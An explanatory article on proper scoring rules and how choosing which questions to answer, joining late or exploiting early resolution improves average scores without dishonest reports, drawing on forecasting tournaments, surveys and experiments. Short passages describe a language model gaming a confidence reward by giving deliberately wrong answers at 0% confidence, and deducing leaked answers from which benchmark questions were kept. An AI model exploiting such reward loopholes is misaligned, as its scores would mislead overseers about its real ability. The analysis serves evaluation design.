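# Choosing which questions to answer: how selection and abstention get around proper scoring rules

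## What does a proper scoring rule guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Tomorrow's weather cannot prove this forecast right or wrong, because a 30% chance allows for both rain and no rain. Weather services, forecasting tournaments and researchers who train language models therefore use scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. The average of these numbers over many forecasts serves as a track record.

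The best-known scoring rules are strictly proper, which means that a reporter (the person or language model being scored) can expect the best score on a question only by stating the probability they believe. This guarantee applies to each question separately. A track record covers many questions, and a reporter who can influence which ones are included can improve their average score while forecasting honestly.

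### The Brier score and the log score

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained of "hedging" and "playing the system": a forecaster often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. He proposed a score based on squared error. Write r for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (r − y)². Lower is better, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the squares for rain and for no rain, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.)

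| Stated probability | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The log score, which goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all other forecasts get negative scores.

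| Stated probability | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The forecasting platform Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, and its *Scores FAQ* warns users about the last two rows, where going from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. A reporter who says 100% and is wrong gets minus infinity under the log score but loses only one point under the Brier score.

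### Why honesty is the best report on a single question

Many reasonable-looking formulas fail to reward honesty. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability assigned to the correct outcome, applied to whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly reports 17% can expect an average score of 0.72, but reporting 5% raises that to 0.80, so the formula rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest report has the higher expected score, at −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

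Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definitions. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the reporter's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. For example, a rule that gives one point whenever the outcome the reporter called more likely happens is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes an outcome has a 70% chance expects 0.7 points for reporting 70%, but also for reporting 51% or 99%, so the rule gives them no incentive to choose the honest report over those two.

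For the Brier score, strict propriety takes three lines of algebra. Let p be the true probability of the event and r the report. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is r². So

expected score = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= p − 2pr + r²

= p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The reporter controls only r, which appears only in the second term. That term is a square, so it is smallest, at zero, when r = p. For the die, the honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.139, against 0.153 for a report of 5% and 0.157 for a report of 30%. If p stands for what the reporter believes instead of the true probability, the same algebra shows that the reporter expects the best score from an honest report, which is what the incentive requires.

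The guarantee applies to expected scores, and actual scores can differ from them for a long time. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works out how long. A forecaster who gives heads a 60% chance on a series of fair coin flips scores 0.01 worse per question on average than a rival who knows the true probabilities, but luck typically moves the difference on any one question by 0.1. The forecaster still has about a 16% chance of beating the rival after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400.

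### The part of the score that honesty cannot change

The other term in the derivation, p(1 − p), remains even when the reporter is completely honest. It is the expected score of someone who knows the exact probability and states it.

| True probability of the event | Expected Brier score of an honest, fully informed reporter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 |
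| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 |

These values are highest when p is 50% and fall to zero at 0% and 100%. The differences between them are large compared with the penalty for a bad report. Misstating a probability by ten points adds 0.01 to the expected score, while the gap between a coin flip and a 5% event is about 0.20, twenty times as much. Someone would have to report 50% for the 5% event to do as badly as an honest reporter does on the coin flip.

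Any scoring rule that makes honesty the only best report (a strictly proper rule) also gives honest reporters a higher expected score on some questions than on others. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the general theory, which splits the expected score into a part that depends only on the true probabilities (the entropy) and a penalty for departing from them (the divergence). An honest reporter incurs no penalty, so their expected score equals the entropy. Under a strictly proper rule, the entropy is a strictly curved function of the true probability p, so it cannot be the same for every question. With the log score, for example, an honest reporter expects −0.69 on a coin flip and −0.20 on a 5% event.

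None of this is a flaw as long as everyone answers the same questions. The derivation compares different reports on one fixed question. Brier's formula takes n occasions as given and averages over them, which suits a weather office, where the next six-hour period arrives whether or not its rain is easy to predict. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, and that otherwise the scores mix the forecaster's skill with the predictability of the events. MacKay compares a place where it rains on half of all days with one where it rains on one day in ten. Forecasters who know only these frequencies will average 0.25 in the first place and 0.09 in the second, a difference due entirely to climate. He concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments on different sets of events.

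An average score is hard to separate into the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the questions, because knowing more lowers the score just as easier questions do. Suppose a forecaster in the wet place, where it rains on half the days, learns to sort the days into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of rain and one with a 10% chance. The forecaster's average Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A forecaster in the dry place gets the same 0.09 without any skill, by forecasting the 10% base rate every day.

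### Terms for reporters who may decline

Abstention means leaving a question unanswered or replying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions the reporter answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. If a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 48 right, its coverage is 60% and its selective accuracy is 80%. Neither figure is very useful alone. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that accuracy over the answered questions doesn't show how much coverage was given up to reach it, while accuracy over all the questions (48% here) counts every abstention as a wrong answer. A model that always abstains has no selective accuracy, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) lists its error rate as undefined because there are no answers to divide by.

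On forecasting platforms, where a question may stay open for months, coverage can also mean the share of that time during which the reporter had an active forecast. Someone who first forecasts halfway through has 50% coverage on that question.

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, it snows on 90% of the days for which the forecaster said 90%, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Calibration doesn't require the forecaster to tell one occasion from another. In Brier's worked example it rained on three of ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing which occasions would be wet. That forecaster scores 0.21 in the one-outcome form of the Brier score, while the real forecasts, which did distinguish the occasions, score better, at about 0.1. Calibration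 also covers only the forecasts a reporter chose to make.

A language model can be a reporter in all these senses. It answers questions and, if prompted, can state a confidence, say 70%, which amounts to a probability forecast that its answer is correct. It can also decline to answer. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as a model's refusal to provide an answer, and the grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count replies such as "I am not sure" and "I can't say" as abstentions. Training a model on a reward means generating many replies, assigning each a reward, and adjusting the model's parameters so that high-reward replies become more likely. The aim is to maximise expected reward (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026). The derivation above also concerns expected score, so the same arithmetic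 applies whether or not a model has anything like a motive. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this penalises abstaining as much as being wrong, which encourages guessing.

### Choices that the rule does not govern

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster predicting a fair coin flip gets the best expected score by saying 50%. Strict propriety doesn't determine whether they should answer at all. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who can choose their questions can expect a better average by skipping the coin flip and predicting an event with a 5% probability. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a forecaster with a good average should sometimes stay silent to protect that average, even when they know the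 exact probability. For a language model, the choice between answering and abstaining depends on the reward for saying "I don't know".

A forecast on an open question can stand for a day or a year, so a platform has to decide how much each day counts. Sempere and Lawsen found that several platforms, including Good Judgment Open, got this wrong by averaging the Brier score over the days until the question resolved. If a question resolved early, its first few days determined the whole score. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening, and that if it happens, it will do so at the two-week mark. Otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. The forecaster states r for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, the score is (1 − r)². If it doesn't, the first two weeks are only 2 of the 52 that count, and the score is (2/52)r². The expected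 score is therefore 0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9(2/52)r². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest at r = 0.74, so the forecaster does best by stating 74% despite believing 10%.

The Brier score is strictly proper on each of those days taken separately, but forecasters have an incentive to misreport when the outcome determines how much each day counts. Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the whole scheduled period, even when a question resolves early, and scoring the remaining days as 0, so each day's weight is fixed in advance. A forecaster can still wait until the answer is nearly obvious, unless the scoring also accounts for coverage.

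A proper scoring rule leaves open which event the probability is about. Tournament organisers settle this when they write the question, but a language model that states its confidence in its own answer chooses the event itself. If its reward were only the Brier score of that confidence, it could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and score a perfect 0 every time. Its confidence would be honest and perfectly calibrated. A serious attempt with an even chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.25, which is worse. Damani and colleagues raise this worry about deliberately wrong answers, and their training reward combines the Brier score with a separate point for being correct. The combination needs careful design. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that badly designed confidence rewards lowered accuracy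 compared with training for accuracy alone, mainly on harder questions.

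## How can choosing questions improve an average when every report is honest?

Every new score pulls an average towards itself. If a reporter has an average Brier score of A over n questions and scores s on one more, the new average is

(nA + s)/(n + 1) = A + (s − A)/(n + 1).

The average improves only if s is below A. A reporter who knows the probability p of an event can work out the expected value of s before answering, because it equals p(1 − p) when the report is honest. They can then answer only the questions likely to lower their average, without misreporting anything. Sempere and Lawsen prove three theorems about this choice, two for the ordinary Brier score and one for scores measured against a crowd.

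### Which questions to skip

Write the reporter's average as p(1 − p), with p no higher than 50%. Any average up to 0.25 has this form. For example, 0.09 is 0.1 × 0.9, so p is 10%. According to Theorem 1, this reporter should skip every question whose probability q lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know q exactly. The proof is short:

1. An honest report on the question has an expected score of q(1 − q).
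2. The quantity x(1 − x) rises steadily as x goes from 0 to 50%. So if q is above p but not above 50%, q(1 − q) is larger than p(1 − p), and answering makes the expected average worse.
3. If q is above 50%, look at the chance that the event does not happen, 1 − q, and repeat the argument.

Sempere and Lawsen's Theorem 2 covers reports that worsen the average whatever happens. If the average is b², with b below 0.5, the reporter has done better than someone who always says 50%. Any report r between b and 1 − b then makes the average worse. It scores r² if the event does not happen and (1 − r)² if it does. Both scores are above b², because r is above b and, since r is below 1 − b, 1 − r is above b too.

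| Present average | Answering worsens the average in expectation | Answering worsens the average for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 28% to 72% | 45% to 55% |
| 0.144 | 17% to 83% | 38% to 62% |
| 0.09 | 10% to 90% | 30% to 70% |
| 0.0475 | 5% to 95% | 22% to 78% |

A reporter with an average of 0.144 should therefore turn down some questions that would probably improve that average. If an event has a 20% chance of happening, an honest report has an 80% chance of scoring 0.04, which would improve the average, and a 20% chance of scoring 0.64. The expected score is 0.16, which is worse than the current average.

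To choose questions this way, the reporter only needs to know roughly how close each question's probability is to 50%, which people can often judge at a glance. Reports that are off by ten percentage points add 0.01 to the expected loss per question, which moves the lower limit at an average of 0.144 only from 17% to 16%.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't help much either. The forum post *A complaint about using average Brier scores* notes that the problem also applies to log scores. It applies to every other strictly proper rule too.

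### Ten questions and a better-informed rival

Suppose three forecasters report honestly on ten open questions. Five of the events have a 5% chance of happening and five have a 40% chance. The first forecaster knows these probabilities and answers every question. The second, the picker, knows the same probabilities but answers only the 5% questions. The third, the rival, answers every question and also learns, for each 40% question, whether the chance is really 20% or 60%, which are equally likely. The rival's expected score on those questions is the average of 0.16 and 0.24, or 0.20.

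| Forecaster | Expected score on the 5% questions | Expected score on the 40% questions | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.0475 | 0.24 | 0.144 |
| Picker | 0.0475 | no answers | 0.0475 |
| Better-informed rival | 0.0475 | 0.20 | 0.124 |

The picker ranks first, far ahead of the rival, even though the rival knew everything the picker did. Skipping the hard questions lowers the average by 0.096, nearly five times as much as the rival's extra information does. To match the picker while answering every question, the rival would need to average 0.0475 on the hard questions too, for example by having good reason to be 95% sure of each outcome.

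The picker's threshold also tightens as the average improves. At an average of 0.144, the picker skips questions with probabilities between 17% and 83%, including the 40% questions, because answering them would be expected to worsen the average. Without the 40% questions, the average is 0.0475, and the picker skips everything between 5% and 95%. That range includes a question with a 10% chance, which would have been expected to improve the old average.

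With a more varied set, this can continue until only one question is left. Seven questions with probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% also have an expected average of 0.144. A forecaster choosing among them in advance would drop the four hardest, which brings the average to 0.049. The 10% question's expected score is now worse than the average, and dropping it brings the average to 0.029. The 5% question is then worse than the average too. Dropping it leaves only the 1% question and gives the best expected average, 0.0099.

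Luck can tighten the threshold too. Someone whose only forecast so far was 5%, on an event that didn't happen, has an average score of 0.0025. To protect that average, they would have to skip every question they would put between 0.25% and 99.75%.

An average score is the total divided by the number of questions answered, and the reporter controls that number. When the reporter skips a hard question, it adds nothing to the total and isn't counted in the divisor, so there is no penalty for skipping it. Brier's weather office had no such control, because it forecast on dates set by the calendar.

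Always dividing the total by ten would not be enough. The picker's total of 0.2375 would become an average of 0.024, and a forecaster who answered nothing would get a perfect 0. Someone also has to decide what score to give an unanswered question.

Whoever writes the questions can also improve the average by choosing them. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) starts from a podcast in which Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus gave the platform's Brier score over about 80 questions as 0.072. The article imagines a competing platform trying to beat this score. Metaculus was asking whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030, so the competitor could ask about 2020 instead. Equally skilled forecasters would get better scores on that question because its answer was more certain. The article doesn't accuse Metaculus of doing this, but an honest forecaster would also expect a score of 0.072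 on events that each had about an 8% chance, so the figure alone is weak evidence of skill.

Forecasters can have good reason to be selective. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting tournaments, advises them to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to improve the forecast. Sempere and Lawsen cite this advice, but object that people need forecasts on particular questions, and that a talent for finding easier ones is not worth rewarding. In the example, the picker skips the five questions where a forecast would reduce uncertainty the most.

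### Scores measured against the crowd

Some competitions use a relative Brier score, which is the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's score on the same question. Lower scores are better. Subtracting the crowd's score removes the effect of the question's difficulty. If the true probability is q, a forecaster who reports q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), and a crowd that forecasts c has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (c − q)². The difference is −(c − q)², so a coin flip is no longer a worse choice than a 5% event. The expected relative score still depends on the size of the crowd's error, which also varies from question to question.

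Theorem 3 applies the averaging argument to this score. A forecaster with an average relative score of r should answer a question only if their expected relative score on it is below r, because a score above r raises the average. They should therefore skip any question where their expected edge over the crowd is smaller than their current average edge.

Sempere and Lawsen give an example in which the crowd says 5% and the forecaster knows for certain that the event will not happen. The forecaster reports 0% and gets a relative score of 0 − 0.05² = −0.0025. (They print −0.00125 because they halve the squared error.) They observe that good forecasters average −0.05 or better. For someone who has averaged exactly −0.05 over twenty questions, this perfect forecast would worsen the average to −0.048. Even a perfect forecast would improve that average only if the crowd were more than 22 points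 from the truth.

Relative scoring thus leads forecasters who choose questions to raise their average to look for ones the crowd has badly wrong instead of easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen accept that this may direct attention to where it is most useful. But it still discourages small corrections, including lowering a forecast from 5% to zero. The problem disappears if a platform adds up relative scores instead of averaging them, although forecasters then gain by copying the crowd on questions they know nothing about.

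### Waiting until a question gets easier

A forecaster can also be selective within a single question. If the score is an average over the days on which they had a forecast standing, they choose how many days count. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments*, give the example of a question open for two days. One person says 75% on both days, another says 75% on the second day only, and the event happens. Both get the same Brier score, 0.0625 in the one-outcome form, although the second person had an extra day of news before forecasting.

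News usually makes forecasts more accurate, so people who join a question late can expect better scores than those who forecast from the start. For example, a question might stand at 50% until an announcement halfway through moves it to either 10% or 90%. Someone who forecasts honestly throughout expects a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 for the first half and 0.09 for the second, an average of 0.17. Someone with the same information who joins after the announcement expects 0.09.

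niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, looked for this pattern in about 45,000 predictions from Metaculus and a similar number from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts. On both sites, forecasts on the same question were generally more accurate when they came closer to the resolution. Across different questions the pattern did not hold, and the correlations between accuracy and time to resolution were close to zero.

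In the PredictionBook data, forecasts made more than five years ahead even scored better than those made less than a year ahead. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons and levels of forecaster experience*, found average Brier scores of 0.140 for the long-range forecasts and 0.162 for the short-range ones. Dillon calculated that with perfect calibration the scores would have been 0.118 and 0.138, so nearly all of the difference comes from the long-range forecasts being closer to 0% or 100%. These numbers fit well with Dillon's explanation that the long-range questions were probably easier, so the better score doesn't mean that the distant future is easier to predict.

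Metaculus has changed how it scores the timing of predictions more than once. Its original scoring put all the weight on a forecaster's last prediction before the question closed, which encouraged waiting. Metaculus's *New scoring system* (2016) announced a switch to averaging over the whole period, to reward early predictions over "sneaking in with a prediction at the end", and last-minute predictions then had hardly any effect. About a week later, Metaculus gave the last prediction extra weight again, partly because the crowd's forecast at closing was probably the most useful information a question produced (*Importance of final predictions restored*, 2016). In 2022 Metaculus dropped the bonus for final predictions so that forecasters would aim for accuracy throughout.

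Metaculus now gives forecasters a score of 0 for the time before their first prediction and includes that time in the average. Its Baseline score is a rescaled log score on which a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. An honest, well-calibrated forecaster can expect to score at least 0 every day, so they give up expected points by waiting.

### When a question ends early

The event can also change the number of days in the average. This made 74% the best report for the forecaster who believed 10%, and it is why Metaculus counts the days after an early resolution as 0.

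Metaculus works through a case with numbers. Alex has a performance review this week and a 20% chance of failing it, which would mean being fired on the spot. If Alex passes, there is still a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% for the other 51 weeks. A forecaster who wants to game the score says 99% this week and 5% afterwards. Their expected Baseline scores, where higher is better, are:

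| Forecasts | Average stops when the question resolves | Time after the resolution counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 24%, then 5% | +36 | +56 |
| 99%, then 5% | +68 | +48 |

If the average stops when the question resolves, the 99% forecast makes up the whole score when Alex is fired this week and one fifty-second of it otherwise. If the average includes the zeros, the forecast's weight is always one fifty-second.

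Metaculus calls this use of zeros "score truncation". Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same solution but describe it as not truncating, because they use "truncating" to mean cutting the period short. The solution is less popular because someone who correctly predicts an early "yes" gets a small score, which often surprises new users.

Without the zeros, the incentive to exaggerate can be enormous. Let t be the chance that the event happens early, and let f be the share of the full period taken up by the early part. If the question otherwise resolves "no" at the end, the report with the best expected Brier score for the early part is t/(t + (1 − t)f). With a 1% chance that something happens on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they enter 1% into their formula as 1 instead of 0.01.)

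Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised it during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted against a correction. Its own professional forecasters use a platform with a proper scoring rule.

Reporters who pick their questions still have an incentive to report honestly, because they choose before anyone knows the outcome. Early resolution, by contrast, makes a forecast's weight depend on the outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) examines the same distinction in forecasts of extreme events. It simulates 10,000 observations and compares an ideal forecast with an "extremist" one that is always 2.5 units too high. Over all the observations, the ideal forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the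 extremist 6.96. Over only the largest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome avoids this distortion.

Researchers who test language models on past events can make a similar selection by accident, because they often take questions from forecasting platforms and keep only those that have since resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model with access to the test date, in 2025, can deduce from the question's inclusion that the answer is "no". Its report would be honest and would score nearly perfectly without any forecasting.

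Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers like this. If a model would otherwise have scored 0.2 on such questions, using the leaked answers to score perfectly on a tenth of the dataset would improve its average by 0.02, as much as the rival in the ten-question example gained from real information. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

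## Do human forecasters pick easy questions?

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters in a geopolitical forecasting tournament tended to select more questions than bad ones. If forecasters commonly protected their average scores by picking easy questions and skipping many others, those who looked best would tend to have answered few questions. Merkle and colleagues extended a statistical model of forecasting ability to account for which questions each person chose, and concluded that these choices carry information about ability beyond what the forecasts provide.

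Knowing how many questions someone answered doesn't tell you which ones they skipped. A person could answer 150 of 199 questions and skip the 49 hardest. Schuler and colleagues warn that some people may have better scores only because they chose easier questions, such as next year's sales in the grocery trade instead of the energy sector. They don't measure how often this happens.

### What the tournament rewarded

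Three of the four researchers behind the 2017 result also worked on the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in IARPA's forecasting tournament, so these forecasters probably faced the project's rules. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes those rules. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer, but had to answer at least 25 in a season to be eligible for payment. Those who met the minimum received $150 after the first year and $250 after the second, regardless of accuracy. Accuracy brought only status, through leaderboards that showed the Brier scores of the top 20 forecasters in each experimental group.

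The project also scored forecasters on questions they skipped, giving them the average Brier score of the others in their group. This removes most of the reward for picking easy questions. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening and everyone else in the group says 30%. Their expected Brier score is 0.25, while a forecaster who correctly says 40% expects 0.24. Answering lowers (improves) that forecaster's expected score by 0.01 compared with skipping. If an event has a 5% chance and the whole group says 5%, answering and skipping give the same expected score.

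Forecasters who wanted to rank high on the leaderboard should therefore have answered whenever they expected to beat their group, and better forecasters can expect to beat it more often. Merkle and colleagues found what we would expect if people were seeking high scores under this rule. We can infer little from this about how the same people would behave on a platform that averages only the questions they answer.

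The link between skill and the number of questions is also less than certain. Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 forecasters who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. On average they tried 121 of the 199 questions, with individual totals from 13 to 199. To remove the effect of question difficulty, the researchers compared each forecaster's Brier score with other people's scores on the same question. The correlation between this adjusted score and the number of questions tried was 0.07, which was not statistically significant. (A higher score is worse, so the forecasters who answered more did very slightly worse, if anything.)

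The two results may differ because their samples differ. Mellers and colleagues left out people who made few predictions or took part for only one year, which removed many of the least engaged participants. If those people forecast both rarely and poorly, a link between skill and activity would be easier to see with them included. One analysis also measures ability as an average of adjusted scores, while the other estimates it with a model.

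Effort on each question mattered more for accuracy than the number of questions answered. Forecasters who revised their predictions more often tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.49 with the adjusted Brier score), as did those who spent longer on a question before forecasting (−0.30). People who answered more questions tended to spend less time on each one (−0.25). A forecaster with a few free hours a week might therefore skip some questions to leave enough time for the others, without considering which are easy.

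### Three reasons for skipping

Forecasters may skip a question because they want to raise their score, because they know they have little to contribute, or because they lack time or interest. These reasons lead to different predictions about which questions they skip and what would persuade them to answer.

| Reason | Questions the forecaster would skip | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
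| Raising one's score | Those with a worse expected score than the forecaster's average | A different scoring rule |
| Knowing one's limits | Those that other people would forecast better | More knowledge of the subject |
| Lack of time or interest | Those on dull topics, or those that open in a busy week | More free time, or payment for each answer |

(The first row assumes that the platform averages the scores of answered questions.)

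Forecasters often have several reasons to skip the same question. Someone protecting a low average Brier score has reason to avoid an election that looks like a coin flip. The same forecaster may also have no special knowledge of the election and need all weekend to research it.

The most useful evidence would be the forecasts people would have made on the questions they skipped. If those forecasts were as good as other people's but the questions were hard, the forecaster was probably protecting a score. If they were worse than other people's, the forecaster had recognised the limits of their knowledge. If the skipped questions were neither harder nor less familiar, lack of time or interest would be the likelier explanation. Ordinary tournament records can't provide this comparison because they contain no forecasts for skipped questions.

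Researchers could also randomly assign forecasters to different scoring rules. Forecasters who skip questions to raise their scores should skip different ones depending on the rule, while those who run out of time should not. Records of which questions each forecaster opened would help too, since someone who never saw a question can't have judged it too hard.

### Economists who don't reply

The European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters provides evidence from outside tournaments. The ECB collects about 55 responses from economists at financial and other institutions. It asks for their best estimates of inflation, unemployment and economic growth, and for probability distributions around them. A wide distribution means the economist is very uncertain.

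López-Pérez (2016), in *Does uncertainty affect non-response to the European Central Bank's survey*, found that fewer economists reply when uncertainty about the economy rises, an effect he describes as statistically and economically significant. Economists who are more uncertain themselves also seem less likely to reply, so average uncertainty may be lower among the replies than across the whole panel.

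Suppose a survey asks 60 economists to forecast inflation. In a calm quarter, half of them expect a typical error of 0.5 percentage points and half expect 1.0, so the average is 0.75. If 90% of the more certain half reply and 70% of the other half do, the average among the replies is 0.72. Then a crisis doubles everyone's expected error, and the response rates fall to 80% and 50%. The true average is now 1.5, but the average among the replies is 1.38. The survey understates uncertainty in both quarters, and by more in the crisis, when people most want to know it.

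Rich and Tracy found in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* that respondents to the same survey differ substantially and persistently in how uncertain they are. A change in who replies can therefore move the average uncertainty even if no one has changed their mind.

Central Banking covered an earlier version of López-Pérez's research under the headline *Overconfident forecasters may be 'overrepresented' in ECB survey*. Economists who state less uncertainty may be overconfident, but they may also know more. Distinguishing the two requires comparing their stated uncertainty with their later errors.

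The survey is not a scored competition, so economists are unlikely to be staying silent to protect an average score. They may stay silent when they are uncertain because they know their limits. They could also lack time, because when the economy is hard to read, forecasts take longer to prepare and economists have more urgent work to do.

### Analysts who drop companies

Stock analysts also choose what to forecast, but the research on them concerns good and bad news more than easy and hard questions. The standard reference is *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (McNichols and O'Brien, 1997). Their research included 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, covering 3,774 companies, according to a Stanford University summary. Analysts tended to start covering a company when their information about it was favourable and to stop when it was unfavourable, so their last report on a company they dropped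 rarely included the bad news.

When pessimistic analysts stop covering a company, the average forecast can become too optimistic even if every published forecast is honest. Suppose five analysts expect a company to earn $0.80, $0.90, $1.00, $1.10 and $1.20 per share, and their average, $1.00, is right. If the two most pessimistic analysts drop out, the average of the other three is $1.10.

Analysts have commercial reasons to keep quiet about bad news. *Finding diamonds in the rough*, a later study of how analysts choose among loss-making companies, lists several from earlier research. An analyst who publishes an unfavourable forecast may lose access to the company's management, harm their employer's investment-banking business and limit trading commissions. These analysts gain by skipping forecasts, as does a forecaster protecting an average score, but a better scoring rule for accuracy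 would not remove the analysts' gain.

The same study examines whether investors can use this selection to identify loss-making companies that will recover. If analysts prefer to follow companies they feel optimistic about, they may expect a recovery when unusually many of them follow a loss-making company, given its size and industry. Merkle and colleagues use question choices in a similar way, but to learn about the forecaster rather than the company.

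Analysts sometimes stop covering a company for reasons unrelated to their opinion of it, such as when their brokerage closes its research department. Comparing these cases with ones where analysts chose to drop a company would help isolate the effect of that choice.

### Experiments that record the skipped answers

*It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) comes closest to the comparison that tournament records can't provide, although it used word analogies instead of forecasts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with four options, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to what?" They had to choose an answer and state their confidence in it before deciding whether to submit it or opt out. Ackerman could therefore check the answers that people withheld. In a pilot with 126 people, requiring an answer first did not significantly change how often they opted out.

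One experiment divided 151 online participants into three groups. One group had to submit every answer, another could click "I don't know", and the third could click a button to skip the question. A correct answer gained two points, a wrong one lost two, and opting out left the total unchanged.

| Group | Opted out | Correct among submitted answers | Correct among withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|
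| Had to submit everything | not allowed | 66% | none withheld |
| Could say "I don't know" | 13% | 74% | 34% |
| Could skip | 15% | 77% | 37% |

With these rewards, submitting an answer raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The withheld answers were right only about a third of the time, so submitting them would have lost points on average. This is good evidence that people can recognise their limits, at least on this kind of question. Withholding those answers also raised their scores, so the experiment can't show whether they cared about staying within their limits or about scoring well.

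A second experiment, with 191 people, separates the motives better. Under one scheme, 63 of them started with the maximum bonus of 60 pence, lost four pence for each wrong answer they submitted, and earned nothing extra for correct answers. The best strategy was to opt out of every question immediately and keep the whole bonus, but only one person did so. The group opted out of 23% of the questions, compared with 12% under the ordinary scheme, and finished with an average of about 30 pence.

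Rewards influenced these participants, since the opt-out rate nearly doubled. But most still submitted answers they believed in when doing so could only cost them money. They may have felt that a paid participant ought to answer, or they may not have noticed the loophole. The stakes were also tiny. Someone with a public track record and years on a forecasting platform has more to gain from skipping questions and more time to work out how.

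In the same experiment, another group of 62 people could earn an extra 20 pence for submitting more than four correct answers per minute. They worked faster, averaging 11 seconds per question instead of 14, but opted out no more often than the group without this bonus (about 12% in both).

Ackerman also found that people opted out at about the same level of confidence however long they had spent on the question. When they submitted an answer, they were less confident in it if it had taken longer. Ackerman's explanation is that people give up once their confidence falls below a fairly stable minimum. This suggests that people choose to opt out, and not only because they have run out of time.

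People can fail to recognise that they don't know an answer when a question is misleading. Ackerman describes an earlier experiment in which participants could answer "I don't know" to two kinds of puzzle. On difficult but straightforward word puzzles, they opted out 25% of the time and got 55% of their submitted answers right. On maths and logic questions designed to suggest a wrong answer, they opted out only 7% of the time and got about 35% right. Forecasters who try to pick easy questions may likewise pick some that only look easy.

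In other experiments that Ackerman reviews, people who opted out more often tended to have higher cognitive ability and better academic results, but in Merkle and colleagues' tournament data, the better forecasters skipped fewer questions. How much someone skips is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and how blank answers were scored.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Another way to test whether people know their limits is to ask a question with no correct answer, such as one about the capital of an invented country. Expertise and effort can't help, so everyone should skip the question, and anyone who answers it is claiming knowledge they can't have.

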